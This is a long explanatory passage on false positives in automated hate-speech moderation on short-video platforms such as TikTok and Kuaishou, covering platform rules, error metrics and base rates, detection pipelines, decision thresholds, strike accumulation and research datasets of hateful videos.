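# Automated Hate-Speech Detection on Short-Video Platforms and Its False Positives

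## What a false positive is and how errors are counted

Short-video platforms are online services where people post and watch clips, mostly a few seconds to a few minutes long, in a continuous feed. TikTok, Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts are the best known internationally; Kuaishou and Bilibili are Chinese examples. Software chooses each viewer's next clip, largely from accounts they do not follow, so a clip by an unknown person can reach a huge audience within hours. Software also searches uploads for clips that break the platform's rules, including its rule against hate speech. TikTok (2025) reported that automation finds and takes down over 85% of the content the company removes for breaking its rules.

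A false positive is an item that the system flags as hateful although it does not break the platform's hate-speech rule. If the platform then takes the item down, the false positive becomes a wrongful removal. A false negative is the opposite error, an item that breaks the rule but that the system does not flag.

Hate is hard to judge in writing and harder to judge in video. A written post carries most of its meaning in its words, whereas a clip spreads it over speech, music, a caption, on-screen text, gesture and facial expression, which can contradict each other. Suppose a woman films herself in silence, looking tired, with an insult to her religion on the screen above her head. The insult alone would be abuse, but her expression and a caption explaining that a stranger sent it to her that morning make the clip a complaint about abuse. Users can also reuse the sound from one clip in another,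 so the same ten seconds of a politician's speech may accompany a supporter's montage and a comedian's mime. TikTok's Duet format places a new clip beside an old one, so a reply to a hateful video can contain the hateful video.

Wang, Koneru, Venkit and colleagues (2025), in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, trace much of the difficulty to intent. They argue that most platform rules and legal definitions make abuse depend on someone's state of mind, usually the speaker's, while software can examine only the content and its context. In their example, ToxicBERT, a text classifier from 2020, labels a joke about killing a housemate over the dishes as a threat. Newer, far more capable language models have little trouble with jokes of that kind. But when a clip and its context contain no evidence of what the author meant, neither a person nor a more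 capable program can determine it. People who do mean harm exploit this by using euphemisms and memes that look innocent to outsiders.

### What the rule forbids and what it allows

Wang and colleagues, drawing on the literature, define hate speech as verbally attacking people or discriminating against them because of characteristics such as race, faith, origin, sex, disability, sexual orientation or gender identity. Platforms need a more detailed definition to enforce. TikTok's rules expanded quickly. According to The Future of Free Speech (2023), a research group on free expression, the 2016 guidelines of Musical.ly, TikTok's forerunner, had no hate-speech provision. TikTok's first traceable guidelines, from January 2020, prohibited incitement to hatred, and a longer text later that month covered attacks on protected groups, slurs and hateful ideologies. Two years later, the company added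 bans on misogyny, misgendering and deadnaming (calling a transgender person by a name they have given up), according to WNYC's *TikTok bans misgendering, deadnaming from its content* (2022).

The rule that took effect on 13 September 2025 appears in full in TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to the state's attorney general. TikTok set 24 September 2026 as the date for new guidelines, according to a log of changes to the company's terms, *Community Guidelines* (2026). The 2025 rule named thirteen protected attributes, among them caste, tribe, serious disease and immigration status. It banned encouraging violence, segregation or discrimination against people because of such an attribute. It also banned:

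- claims of supremacy over a protected group, conspiracy theories about one, and the symbols of hateful movements;
- denying or minimising well-documented atrocities, such as the Holocaust;
- comparing people to animals or objects, or portraying a group as inherently dangerous;
- blaming a whole group for the act of one member;
- hateful slurs, misgendering and deadnaming.

TikTok treated stereotypes, generalisations and insinuations that might demean a protected group less strictly than banned content. They could stay online, but only for adults and outside the For You feed, the app's main stream of recommendations.

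The rule then listed what it allowed. Members of a targeted community could reclaim a slur or stereotype in a way that did not degrade, for instance in a song or as a name for themselves. Users could discuss public policies that affect protected groups without making hateful attacks. The rule also allowed documentary and educational material that raises awareness of hate, fiction and art that do not promote it, and criticism and satire of hateful acts or ideologies. The allowance for criticism and satire covers much of what researchers call counter-speech, which quotes, shows or answers hate to oppose it.

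Nearly every permitted use can contain the same words or images as a forbidden one. TikTok (2020) acknowledged that communities were reclaiming language that once demeaned them. In another statement, archived by UQAM as *Our continued fight against hate and harassment*, TikTok allowed people to reclaim a term but not to use it to attack somebody. To apply that rule, a system has to work out who is speaking and about whom. TikTok's rule on hateful organisations also required creators of seemingly neutral clips, such as one quoting a hateful figure, to make clear that they did not intend to promote him. Instagram's 2024 guidelines likewise asked people who shared hate speech in order to challenge it to express that intent clearly. A deadpan parody may therefore break the letter of a rule, and its removal would then not count as a false positive, however unjust it seems to its creator.

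A platform's rule is a term of its contract with users, while illegal hate speech is speech that a state prohibits by law. The two overlap only in part. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany and lawful in the United States, but TikTok's rule banned it in both. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties on moderation, explanation, appeal and reporting for online platforms, separates illegality from breach of a platform's terms in the explanations that platforms must file. One such explanation, the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026), records that TikTok removed an item in May 2026 after a report, citing a conflict with the harassment rule in its terms. A removal of that kind can be correct under the contract even if the item was legal.

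What counts as an error therefore changes when a platform's rules change. Open Terms Archive's *LinkedIn removes hate speech protections for transgender individuals* records that Meta, which owns Instagram, dropped several hate-speech protections in January 2025, including some for gender identity. In its *2026 Social Media Safety Index*, the American LGBTQ organisation GLAAD accused Meta and YouTube of policy changes that made LGBTQ people less safe, and found no decline at TikTok. Flagging a clip for misgendering is correct on a platform that forbids misgendering but a false positive on one that doesn't. Smaller differences between rules have the same effect. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* lists age among its protected attributes, whereas TikTok's 2025 list left it out and mentioned age-related protections separately. This means error rates from two platforms are not directly comparable,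 even if both use the same software.

### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Once the rule is fixed, every decision about a clip has one of four outcomes.

| | System flags the clip | System does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Clip breaks the rule** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| **Clip does not break the rule** | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these four counts:

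- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that really break the rule.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of rule-breaking items that the system flags.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that the system flags.
- Prevalence = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all uploads that really break the rule.
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all decisions that are right.

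Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both involve false positives, but precision is calculated over all flagged clips and the false-positive rate over all harmless clips. A false-positive rate of 0.5% means that the system flags one harmless clip in 200. That rate alone doesn't determine what share of the flags are mistakes, because the share also depends on how many harmless clips there are for every hateful one.

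In an invented example, users upload 1,000,000 clips, of which 2,000 (0.2%) are hateful. The system catches 90% of these, so it correctly flags 1,800 and misses 200. It also wrongly flags 4,990 of the other 998,000 clips, a false positive rate of 0.5%. Precision is therefore 1,800 out of 6,790 total flags, or about 27%, which means nearly three in four flags are wrong.

The same system is 99.5% accurate. It makes the right decision on 994,810 clips out of a million, but 993,010 of those decisions are to leave a harmless clip alone. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate, with a recall of zero. When hateful clips are rare, accuracy mostly measures how rare they are, so a system can be 99% accurate even if most of its flags are mistakes.

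Bayes' theorem gives the general relation:

Precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

If recall stays at 90% and the false-positive rate at 0.5%, precision can range from near zero to near 100% depending only on prevalence. These figures are also invented, and the counts are clips per million uploads.

| Prevalence | Hateful clips | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
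|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 200 | 180 | 4,999 | 3.5% |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 4,990 | 26.5% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,950 | 64.5% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 4,500 | 95.2% |
| 50% | 500,000 | 450,000 | 2,500 | 99.4% |

The number of false flags barely changes across the first three rows, while the number of correct ones grows fiftyfold. The two are equal at a prevalence of about 0.55%. To reach 90% precision at a prevalence of 0.2%, the system would have to cut its false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.02%, or one harmless clip in 5,000, without losing any recall. The bottom row shows why a researcher who tests a system on a collection that is half hateful will measure higher precision than the system can maintain on ordinary uploads.

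It is hard to know how realistic a prevalence of 0.2% is, but removal figures from 2021 give some context. In the third quarter of that year, TikTok removed about 1% of uploads, and about 1.5% of those removals were for hateful behaviour, according to WNYC. That is roughly 150 clips per million uploads. This figure includes clips TikTok removed by mistake and excludes the hate it missed, so it cannot stand in for prevalence. It does show that the invented system would be unsuitable for removing clips automatically, because per million uploads its false flags alone are about 33 times as numerous as all of TikTok's hate removals in that quarter. A platform has to keep its false-positive rate far lower or have people check the flags before it acts on them. Which it does depends largely on the threshold, the score above which the system acts on an item or sends it to a person.

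The overall false-positive rate also doesn't show whose clips are wrongly flagged. Suppose that 1% of the harmless clips in the example, 9,980 of them, are counter-speech or contain reclaimed slurs, and that the system flags a fifth of these, or 1,996. The other 2,994 false flags fall on the remaining 988,020 harmless clips, a rate of 0.3%. The overall rate is still 0.5%, but 40% of the false flags fall on 1% of the harmless clips. A very low overall rate therefore can neither confirm nor refute complaints from users who say they are constantly flagged.

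### Who decides that a flag was wrong

All these formulas require knowing which clips break the rule. In practice, annotators usually decide this by labeling examples according to written instructions, and they disagree about hate even after training. Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off in how much context annotators see. Annotators who see only a sentence may misread it. If they also see the conversation and the author's history, they have more to interpret, and their own backgrounds influence how they interpret it. More context may therefore bring labels closer to what the author meant but also reduce agreement between annotators.

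The same authors reviewed 42 papers on datasets of online abuse, most of them about text. Twenty mentioned intent in the annotation process, 15 gave annotators any context, and only three did both and also asked whom the abuse targeted. These omissions do the most damage with quoted abuse and reclaimed slurs, because the words are the same as in a real attack and what differs is the speaker and the occasion. A system trained on these labels may learn the annotators' mistakes, and a test that uses similar labels will then count those mistakes as correct.

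Reviewers' judgments can change the measures considerably. In the invented example, 1,800 of the 6,790 flagged clips were labelled hateful and 4,990 harmless, so precision was 27%. If a stricter panel decided that 600 of the harmless clips did break the rule, precision would rise to 35%. With the same software, precision would fall from 27% to 22% if a more lenient panel accepted 300 of the hateful clips as satire. Labelling errors distort the measures more when hate is rare. If reviewers labelled all one million uploads and wrongly marked only 0.3% of the harmless ones as hateful, they would produce 2,994 spurious cases of hate, more than the 2,000 real ones.

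Outside the laboratory, the platform itself often decides whether a removal was an error. *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (Full Fact, April 2026) reports that TikTok removed a video in which a staff member of the British fact-checking charity advised viewers how to avoid misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok cited its rule on violent and criminal behaviour and rejected the charity's appeal. This was not a hate-speech case, but it raises the same counting problem. The removal counts as correct if the platform's final decision is taken as the truth, and as an error if the publisher's view is. Creators and platforms each have an interest in believing they were right, so an error rate means little unless the reader knows whose judgement it relies on.

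### What a false positive can lead to

Some false positives cause only a delay, because a moderator reviews the flagged clip and clears it. Others end in a penalty. The TikTok filing lists removal, a warning, suspension of features such as direct messages, and an account ban. A clip can also have its visibility reduced, meaning it stays online but drops out of recommendations or search. When TikTok removes content, it tells the user why. If a clip becomes ineligible for the For You feed, the creator can find the reason in the app's analytics menu, but only after turning analytics on, so a creator may notice only that the clip has few viewers.

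Removals can add up, because each violation gives the account a strike, which counts towards a ban. TikTok counts strikes by policy area or by feature, gives violations of its hateful-ideologies policy more weight than spam, and lets strikes expire after 90 days. Someone who posts every day about racism and quotes it therefore runs a greater risk of a ban than someone who does so once a year, even if the system is equally likely to misjudge any one of their clips. She may also lose income if a platform pays her by views or a sponsor pays for her reach. Restoring a clip a week later does not recover the audience it would have had on the first day.

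## How a platform's system reads a video and decides

In April 2026 TikTok told California's attorney general how it moderates videos, in the same filing that contains its hate-speech rule. The account covers the second half of 2025 and has few numbers. Engineers at TikTok, Kuaishou and ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, have published more detailed papers. Those papers cover rule-breaking of every kind and seldom single out hate, so their figures are only indirect evidence about hate speech.

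Suppose a Roma student replies on TikTok to a politician who has called her people vermin. In a 40-second video, she plays six seconds of his speech, writes his sentence across the screen, and spends the rest answering him in an angry voice. TikTok's rule permits this as criticism of hate. But her video contains the insult, the politician's voice and his party's emblem, so a system that searches for these will find them.

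### Before anyone sees the video

Software checks an upload before it appears on the platform. According to the filing, the software examines keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio. If it finds nothing, the video goes live. If it finds a possible violation, it removes the video at once when its confidence is high and otherwise sends it to a moderator, who must clear the video before it goes live.

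Over 96% of the content that TikTok's automation removed in 2024 had no views. Early removal spares the people whom a hateful video would have hurt. It also means that usually only the creator can notice when the software is wrong.

### Pictures, writing and sound

Software processes a video as a series of still images, called frames, with a soundtrack. Computer-vision models trained on labelled pictures search the frames for objects such as weapons and hate symbols. Emblems suit this method because their shapes hardly vary. TikTok wrote in its *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* for the second half of 2020 that it could detect hateful flags and icons but that hate speech was still a challenge to find proactively. According to Social Media Today, TikTok's hate-speech report to the European Union for the second half of 2025 again gives the emblems and logos of hate groups as an example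 of what its vision models detect. When a harmless video sets off such a model, it is usually because the video shows the symbol for a reason other than hate, as in a history lesson, a news report or, in the student's case, a clip with an emblem on the politician's lectern.

To save computing power, a system may examine only a sample of a video's frames. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a recent ByteDance moderation system in *UNIVID* and acknowledge that it can miss a violation visible in only one frame. Sampling can also harm an innocent creator. If she shows an insult and then, for half a second, a card that reads "someone sent me this", the sample may include the insult and miss the card.

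Optical character recognition finds the parts of a frame that look like text and converts them into characters that a language model can process. It keeps only the words, so the politician's sentence comes out as a statement that Roma are vermin, without the colour or layout that would show a viewer that the student is quoting.

Speech recognition turns the soundtrack into a transcript. Engineers usually measure its mistakes by the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a TikTok model on recordings in 18 languages. Its error rate was 5.5% in Portuguese and 6.5% in English but 45.5% in Arabic. A small Google model made fewer than half as many errors in Arabic, so the difficulty of the language cannot fully explain the result. Ye and colleagues warn that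 filters used to clean training data tend to discard minority languages and poor recordings. A misheard word can appear in the transcript as a slur that nobody said, and with this model the risk is much greater for an Arabic speaker than for a Portuguese speaker.

Even a perfect transcript leaves out tone, volume and background noise. Ye and colleagues describe how videos are wrongly flagged when the transcript keeps the risky words but loses the sound and picture that make them harmless. They tried giving the model the sound itself, and compared the two methods on videos that might break TikTok's sexual-content or violence rules, but did not test hate speech. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all possible thresholds. A perfect system scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.12 on the sexual-content set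 and 0.08 on the violence set. Replacing the transcript with sound and retraining the whole model raised the score from 0.447 to 0.554 for sexual content, but only from 0.559 to 0.580 for violence, a gain that could be due to chance.

They also found that better transcription does not necessarily improve moderation. With the same training budget, a model trained mainly to transcribe made fewer transcription errors than one trained more on reasoning about sound (20.3% versus 29.9% across languages), but scored lower on both kinds of violation.

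TikTok also compares the soundtrack with a bank of audio from past violations, and its classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) look for altered versions of those clips. A match shows only that the sound is present. If the bank contains the politician's speech, both the student's six-second clip and a supporter's montage will match it.

### Words, copies and near copies

The text tools start with keyword lists. In an earlier filing, covering the last quarter of 2023, TikTok explained that it searches comments, captions and profile descriptions for slurs and combinations of emoji, and that it also applies keyword lists to audio. A list flags a reclaimed slur exactly as it flags an attack, because it compares only the characters. TikTok therefore adds language-processing models that consider the surrounding words, for terms that are hateful in some sentences and acceptable in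 others. These models help when the context is in the text, but they cannot detect context that is in a facial expression.

To catch repeat uploads, platforms use hashing, which computes a short code from each file so that near-identical files get near-identical codes. This finds copies reliably, but the typical false positive is a video that includes the original in order to respond to it, such as a Duet.

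Embeddings extend the idea from copies to resemblance. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a video's content, and a model learns to give similar videos similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A moderation system can represent each video as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare two videos by their cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. In *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain how TikTok uses this score against new harmful trends. They trained the model on 430 million videos, 230 million of which had detailed labels. It learned to give similar embeddings to videos with the same risk label and different embeddings to videos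 with different labels, even when they look alike. When a trend appears, moderators or a clustering program choose a few "seed" videos. The system scores each new upload by its highest similarity to any seed, and uses preset thresholds to decide whether to send it to human review, restrict it or escalate it.

The method can respond to a new trend within a day, whereas retraining a classifier took five days on average. In its own test on 25 trends, it scored 0.96 for the area under the precision-recall curve, against 0.35 for a conventional classifier. But the harmless videos in that test were a random sample, and few random videos mock or condemn a particular trend. Videos that do are the harmless ones most likely to resemble a seed, so the score is a poor guide to how often the system flags parodies or rebuttals. As a safeguard, Liang and colleagues can select seeds by their past precision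 and keep adjusting seeds and thresholds as results come in, which helps if the people checking the results recognise rebuttals.

### Combining the signals

In late fusion, a separate model scores each signal in the video, and a further step merges the scores. Suppose the on-screen sentence in the student's video scores 0.95 for hate, her face and gestures 0.10, and the title, "My answer to him", also 0.10. A system that uses the highest score flags the video. One that uses the average, 0.38, probably doesn't, but it would also clear a real attack written over footage of a sunset. Under either rule, the system can't use the title to interpret the sentence, because the text model has already scored the sentence alone.

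Early fusion joins the signals before any model scores them, so a single model can learn that an insult followed by an answer differs from an insult by itself. It needs examples of the two together to learn this, and those are rarer than examples of either part. If most of the training videos that contain a certain slur are attacks, the model may still treat the slur as enough to classify a video as hate speech.

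Liang and colleagues use a method between the two. Separate encoders process the picture and the text, and a step called cross-attention then adjusts the representation of each using the other before the system calculates a similarity. This method scored 0.96 on the 25 trends, compared with 0.89 for pictures alone. The researchers did not compare it with late fusion.

### A cheap filter and an expensive judge

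The most capable tools now in use are multimodal models, which are large language models that take in pictures as well as text. In its April 2026 filing, TikTok says it is "starting to use" language models for moderation. The obstacle is cost. Yang and colleagues put the price of moderating a million videos at about $180 with ByteDance's own model and $3,444 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At those rates, a platform that receives 100 million videos a day would pay about $18,000 a day with ByteDance's model and $344,000 with Gemini.

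The usual answer is a cascade, in which a cheap model discards most uploads and an expensive one judges the rest. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Filter-And-Refine*, built one at TikTok. Its first stage compares uploads with a bank of high-risk seed videos and drops 97.5% of the traffic. The second stage is a multimodal model that answers whether the video breaks a rule. Engineers take the model's raw values for "yes" and "no", written *y* and *n* here, and turn them into a score between 0 and 1:

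score = e^y / (e^y + e^n)

The cascade cost 1.5% of what it would have cost to run the large model on everything. Wang and colleagues at TikTok measured quality by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best version reached an F1 of 61.3%, against 36.8% for an older kind of classifier. This is a large gain on difficult material, since the test videos had all passed the first filter. The score is still modest, because if precision and recall were equal, about four flags in ten would be wrong.

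In live use on 12 kinds of violation, which the paper does not name, the number of videos the system acted on rose by 41% and precision by 19%. The number of mistakes could still have risen, because the system acted more often. If precision had started at 50% and the 19% was a relative increase, it would have risen to about 60%. For every 100 earlier actions, 50 of them wrong, the new system would then take 141, about 57 of them wrong. With a relative increase, the number of wrongful actions would have fallen only if precision had started above about 60%.

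ByteDance's UNIVID is also a cascade, and it replaced more than 1,000 models that each served a single policy. Its central model writes a short caption describing each video. A first filter combines this caption with on-screen text, the title and other risk signals, and applies a separate threshold for each policy. A second model then examines the frames again, along with the transcript, on-screen text, title, region, and the user's nickname and profile text. It either approves the video or identifies the policy the video breaks.

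Captions can leave out the context that shows a video is counter-speech. When Yang and colleagues tested the captioning model, they told it to focus on details that might break a rule and not to describe feelings or atmosphere. Its captions included 54% of the rule-breaking events in videos that broke a rule, 32% of the other events in those videos, and 29% of the events in harmless videos. A caption of the student's video might therefore mention that a man calls Roma vermin but omit that a woman answers him. The second model can correct this because it receives the frames, but by then the caption has already helped to mark the video as risky.

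An optional step searches about 100,000 past violations for the three most similar to the new video and adds them to the model's instructions. Because the collection holds only violations, the model receives three examples that favor flagging the video and none of similar videos that moderators cleared. Yang and colleagues report the effect of this step in a simulation. If their "violation rate" is the share of videos that the model labels as violations, their figures imply the following counts per million videos judged.

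| Version | Flags | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier set of separate tools | 13,800 | 10,488 | 3,312 |
| New single model | 13,400 | 11,444 | 1,956 |
| New model with precedents | 14,800 | 11,588 | 3,212 |

The new model is better on both measures. The precedents then add about 140 correct flags and 1,260 false ones, though the 140 is uncertain because the published rates are rounded. Yang and colleagues recommend using the precedents when finding more violations is the priority.

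They report that the whole system's "overkill rate" fell from 35.4% to 22.3%, but they don't define the term. It may mean the share of actions that were mistaken, in which case more than one in five were still wrong. It is very unlikely to mean the false-positive rate, because the platform would then be acting against more than a fifth of all harmless uploads. The share of views that went to missed violations fell from 0.255% to 0.146%.

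Kuaishou's system, KuaiMod, writes out its reasoning to reach a verdict. In *VLM as Policy*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained it to describe the frames first, then analyse the title, on-screen text and transcript. If the case is still doubtful, it considers users' comments before giving a verdict with reasons. Comments can reveal a coded insult that outsiders would miss, but those from hostile viewers can also count against an unpopular minority creator.

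Lu and colleagues tested KuaiMod on 1,000 Kuaishou videos, 422 of which broke a rule. Accuracy was 92.4%, precision 97.0% and recall 84.6%. It wrongly flagged 11 of the 578 harmless videos, or 1.9%, down from 7.8% before an extra round of training in which the model compared right and wrong answers to the same case. But the harmless videos came from a queue of high-quality content that no user had reported and almost nobody had disliked. That queue would rarely include a reply to a racist politician, so the false-positive rate for controversial but permitted speech is probably higher than 1.9%. And if only 0.2% of videos broke a rule, precision would fall to about 8% at the same recall and false-positive rate.

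Kuaishou applies the model to about 600,000 videos a day. In a live experiment, it ran the model on videos with more than five user reports and stopped promoting those the model classified as violations. User reports fell by 24% on one Kuaishou service and 19% on another. This is weak evidence about false positives, because reports would fall whenever a platform stops promoting heavily reported videos, whether or not they broke a rule. Kuaishou's later training is more relevant to false positives because when users object to a video that moderators have cleared, engineers can add it to the training data with an explanation of why it breaks no rule.

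### Where the threshold comes from

All these systems end in a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the platform acts. Decision theory gives a simple answer. Let *p* be the probability that the video breaks the rule, C_FP the cost of a wrongful removal and C_FN the cost of leaving a hateful video online. Removal has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving the video up has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Removal is the cheaper choice when

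p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold is 50% if both errors are equally bad, and 90% if a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a miss. If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold falls to 10%, and the platform will remove many videos that it believes are probably harmless. The formula doesn't determine how bad each error is, and an advertiser, a creator and a person whom the video attacks would each judge that differently.

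Human review adds a third choice. Suppose it costs R and the moderator always judges correctly. Review is then the cheapest option for any *p* between R / C_FN and 1 − R / C_FP. If review costs 1 unit, a wrongful removal 10 and a miss 20, the platform should leave up videos with *p* below 5%, automatically remove those above 90%, and send the rest to moderators. If the cost of review doubles, the range for review narrows to 10–80%. A platform that makes review scarcer, for example by cutting moderation staff, therefore has a reason to automate more removals even if its software has not improved.

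The argument depends on the scores being calibrated, meaning that nine in ten videos with a score of 0.9 break the rule. A system can be calibrated overall but not for one kind of speech. Suppose 1,000 videos score 0.9 and 900 of them break the rule. If 50 of the 1,000 are rebuttals like the student's and only ten of those break the rule, a rebuttal with that score has a 20% chance of being a violation, but the platform will treat the chance as 90%.

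A miss does more harm when more people watch the video, so TikTok's systems may send a video with many views to moderators even if the first check found nothing. In the example above, if a large audience makes a miss ten times as harmful, review becomes worthwhile at a probability of 0.5% instead of 5%. The student's video may therefore be reviewed again if it becomes popular, which creates another chance for someone to misjudge it.

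### Who decides hate cases

TikTok says it removes content automatically when violations are "most clear-cut", such as nudity and youth safety violations. It lists hate speech, misinformation and harassment among the subjects that require a moderator to understand context, which suggests that people decide most hate cases. TikTok's April 2026 filing has no figures to confirm this. California's original law, as printed in Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022), required platforms to report whether employees, AI software, partners or users had flagged and acted on content, but TikTok omitted its figures by category because federal courts had found that part of the law unconstitutional.

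The best evidence therefore comes from TikTok's filing for the last quarter of 2023, before those rulings. TikTok reported removing 579,892 videos in the United States for hate speech, and attributed 66,172 actions to automated moderation and 517,194 to human moderation. These add up to slightly more than the total because TikTok can moderate a video more than once. Software took about 11% of the actions, which supports the company's description, but that still meant roughly 700 videos a day in one country with no human decision. For misinformation, which TikTok also says needs context, software took about half of the actions.

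These figures show who took the final action, not how the video reached a moderator. Many of the 517,194 cases may have begun with an automated flag. TikTok's tools also point out suspicious items to moderators, such as an extremist emblem in a frame. This saves time, but it may draw the moderator's attention to the emblem on the lectern and away from the student's answer.

Routing may have changed since 2023. Ye and colleagues cite TikTok's figures for Europe in the second half of 2025, when the company removed about 112 million items and acted on 93.8% of them without human review. Hate speech is a small part of all removals, so the overall figure could be that high even if moderators had decided every hate case. A record in the European Commission's database shows that TikTok sometimes automates judgments about abusive speech. It labels the removal of a text item for harassment on 18 May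 2026, the day the user posted it, as "Fully automated". The harassment removal mentioned in the previous section, which followed a report, is labelled "Not Automated". Neither case concerned hate speech or a video, and two records cannot establish a proportion. It is unknown how often TikTok now removes a video for hate without human review.

### How strikes build up

Simple probability shows how fast the risk grows for someone who posts often. If the false-positive rate is *f* and each decision is independent of the others, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* harmless videos is

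1 − (1 − f)^n

For 200 harmless videos, the formula gives these results.

| False-positive rate | Average number of false flags | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 63% |
| 1% | 2 | 87% |
| 5% | 10 | over 99.9% |

If moderators catch four out of five false flags at the 0.5% rate, the rate of wrongful strikes is 0.1%, and the chance of at least one wrongful strike falls from 63% to 18%.

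TikTok's strikes expire after 90 days, so the risk of a ban depends on how many a user gets within that period. Someone who posts two harmless videos a day posts 180 in that time. Suppose that every false flag becomes a strike and that three strikes lead to a ban. The three-strike limit is hypothetical, since TikTok's real limits vary by policy. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, this user has about a 6% chance of getting at least three strikes in a given 90 days. At 5%, which is possible for someone who posts about racism, the chance is 99%.

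False flags on a single creator's videos are probably not independent. The videos share her voice, vocabulary and subject, and in a system like UNIVID they also share her nickname and profile text. If one of these misleads the model once, it is likely to do so again. Suppose one creator in ten has a false-positive rate of 5% and the others have a rate of zero. The average is still 0.5%, but after 200 harmless videos each, only 10% of creators have had a false flag, instead of the 63% expected if every video had an independent 0.5% chance of one. Those 10% have had ten each on average.

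Errors can also cluster in time. A new keyword or a lower threshold may catch several of the student's old and new videos in the same week. If a moderator wrongly confirms her first reply as hateful and the platform adds it to the bank of known violations, the similarity system will search for videos like it, and the closest matches are likely to be her own next replies.

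## Laboratory tests on collections of hateful videos

Outsiders cannot run the moderation systems of TikTok or Kuaishou on videos of their own choosing, so university researchers build their own detectors and test them on collections of videos that people have labelled. Platforms do not use these detectors, and the collections are small. But other researchers can repeat the tests, and the published scores are usually enough to work out how many harmless videos a detector flagged.

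### How researchers build and use a collection

Collections are usually built the way Das, Raj and colleagues (2023) built *HateMM*, the first to be widely used. They searched BitChute, a lightly moderated video site popular with the far right, for slurs against protected groups. The search returned about 8,000 links, from which they could download about 6,000 videos. Four computer-science undergraduates labelled 1,083 of these, following a codebook adapted from YouTube's hate-speech policy. Two students watched each video independently, and a doctoral student settled disagreements. The final labels were 431 hateful videos and 652 harmless ones. In the hateful videos, the students also marked the hateful passages and the group attacked.

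Das and colleagues measured the students' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.625. If each student called about 40% of the videos hateful, they would agree on 52% by chance, so this kappa means they agreed on about 82%. A third person decided the "correct" label for the rest, nearly one video in five. On the same assumption, a typical student matched the final label about 91% of the time, a useful comparison for the detectors' accuracy.

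Researchers test a detector on videos they kept out of its training. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the collection into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. Each video is classified once, by a detector that did not train on it.

Papers usually report accuracy or macro-F1 first. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and for harmless videos. Both measures combine missed hate and false flags into one number, so two detectors with the same score can wrongly flag very different shares of harmless videos.

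### The main collections

MultiHateClip (2024) contains 1,000 English videos from YouTube and 1,000 Chinese videos from Bilibili. They average roughly half a minute, against more than two minutes in HateMM, so they are closer to what people watch on TikTok. *Multimodal Hate Detection Using Dual-Stream Graph Neural Networks* (Yue, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists 662 of the English videos as harmless, 256 as offensive and 82 as hateful. Most tests merge "offensive" with "hateful". A detector that flagged exactly those 338 videos would get a perfect score, but on a platform that bans only hate, 256 of the flags would be false positives.

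*ImpliHateVid* (Rehman, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,009 English videos from BitChute and Odysee, two lightly moderated sites. About half are harmless, and the rest are split almost equally between explicit hate and implicit hate, which expresses prejudice through coded language or context. The paper's example of implicit hate is a clip about why "liberals get away with political violence", although its codebook does not list political opinion as a protected characteristic. A detector trained on such labels may flag political criticism as hate. Transcripts average 175 words for harmless videos and 80 to 85 for hateful ones, so a detector could use length to separate them without learning anything about hate.

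*HateClipSeg* (Wang, Wang and Lee, 2025) uses shorter units, dividing 435 videos from YouTube and BitChute into 11,714 segments that average about nine seconds. Ten undergraduates labelled the segments, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then relabelled the disputed ones.

| Collection | Videos | Labels | Share of videos with each unwanted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateMM | 1,083 | Hateful or not | 40% hateful |
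| MultiHateClip, English half | 1,000 | Hateful, offensive or normal | 8% hateful, 26% offensive |
| ImpliHateVid | 2,009 | Explicit hate, implicit hate or neither | 25% explicit, 25% implicit |
| HateClipSeg | 435 | Normal, or one or more of five offensive types | 87% offensive, including 45% hateful |

DeHate (2025) has 6,688 videos from BitChute and TikTok, 32% of them hateful. In *MexHat*, Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante (2026) assembled about 1,000 clips in Mexican Spanish, because most collections are in English and hateful meaning often depends on local culture.

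### Four detectors, step by step

MoRE, a detector for short videos that Lang and colleagues published in 2025, first retrieves labelled videos similar to the new one, both hateful and harmless. Small networks called experts, each specialising in one type of input, then use the retrieved videos to help assess the new one. A router decides how much weight to give each expert for each video. ByteDance's UNIVID retrieves only past violations, whereas MoRE also retrieves harmless videos, which can be evidence that the new video is harmless. They would help the Roma student from the previous section if the collection contained rebuttals like hers, labelled as harmless.

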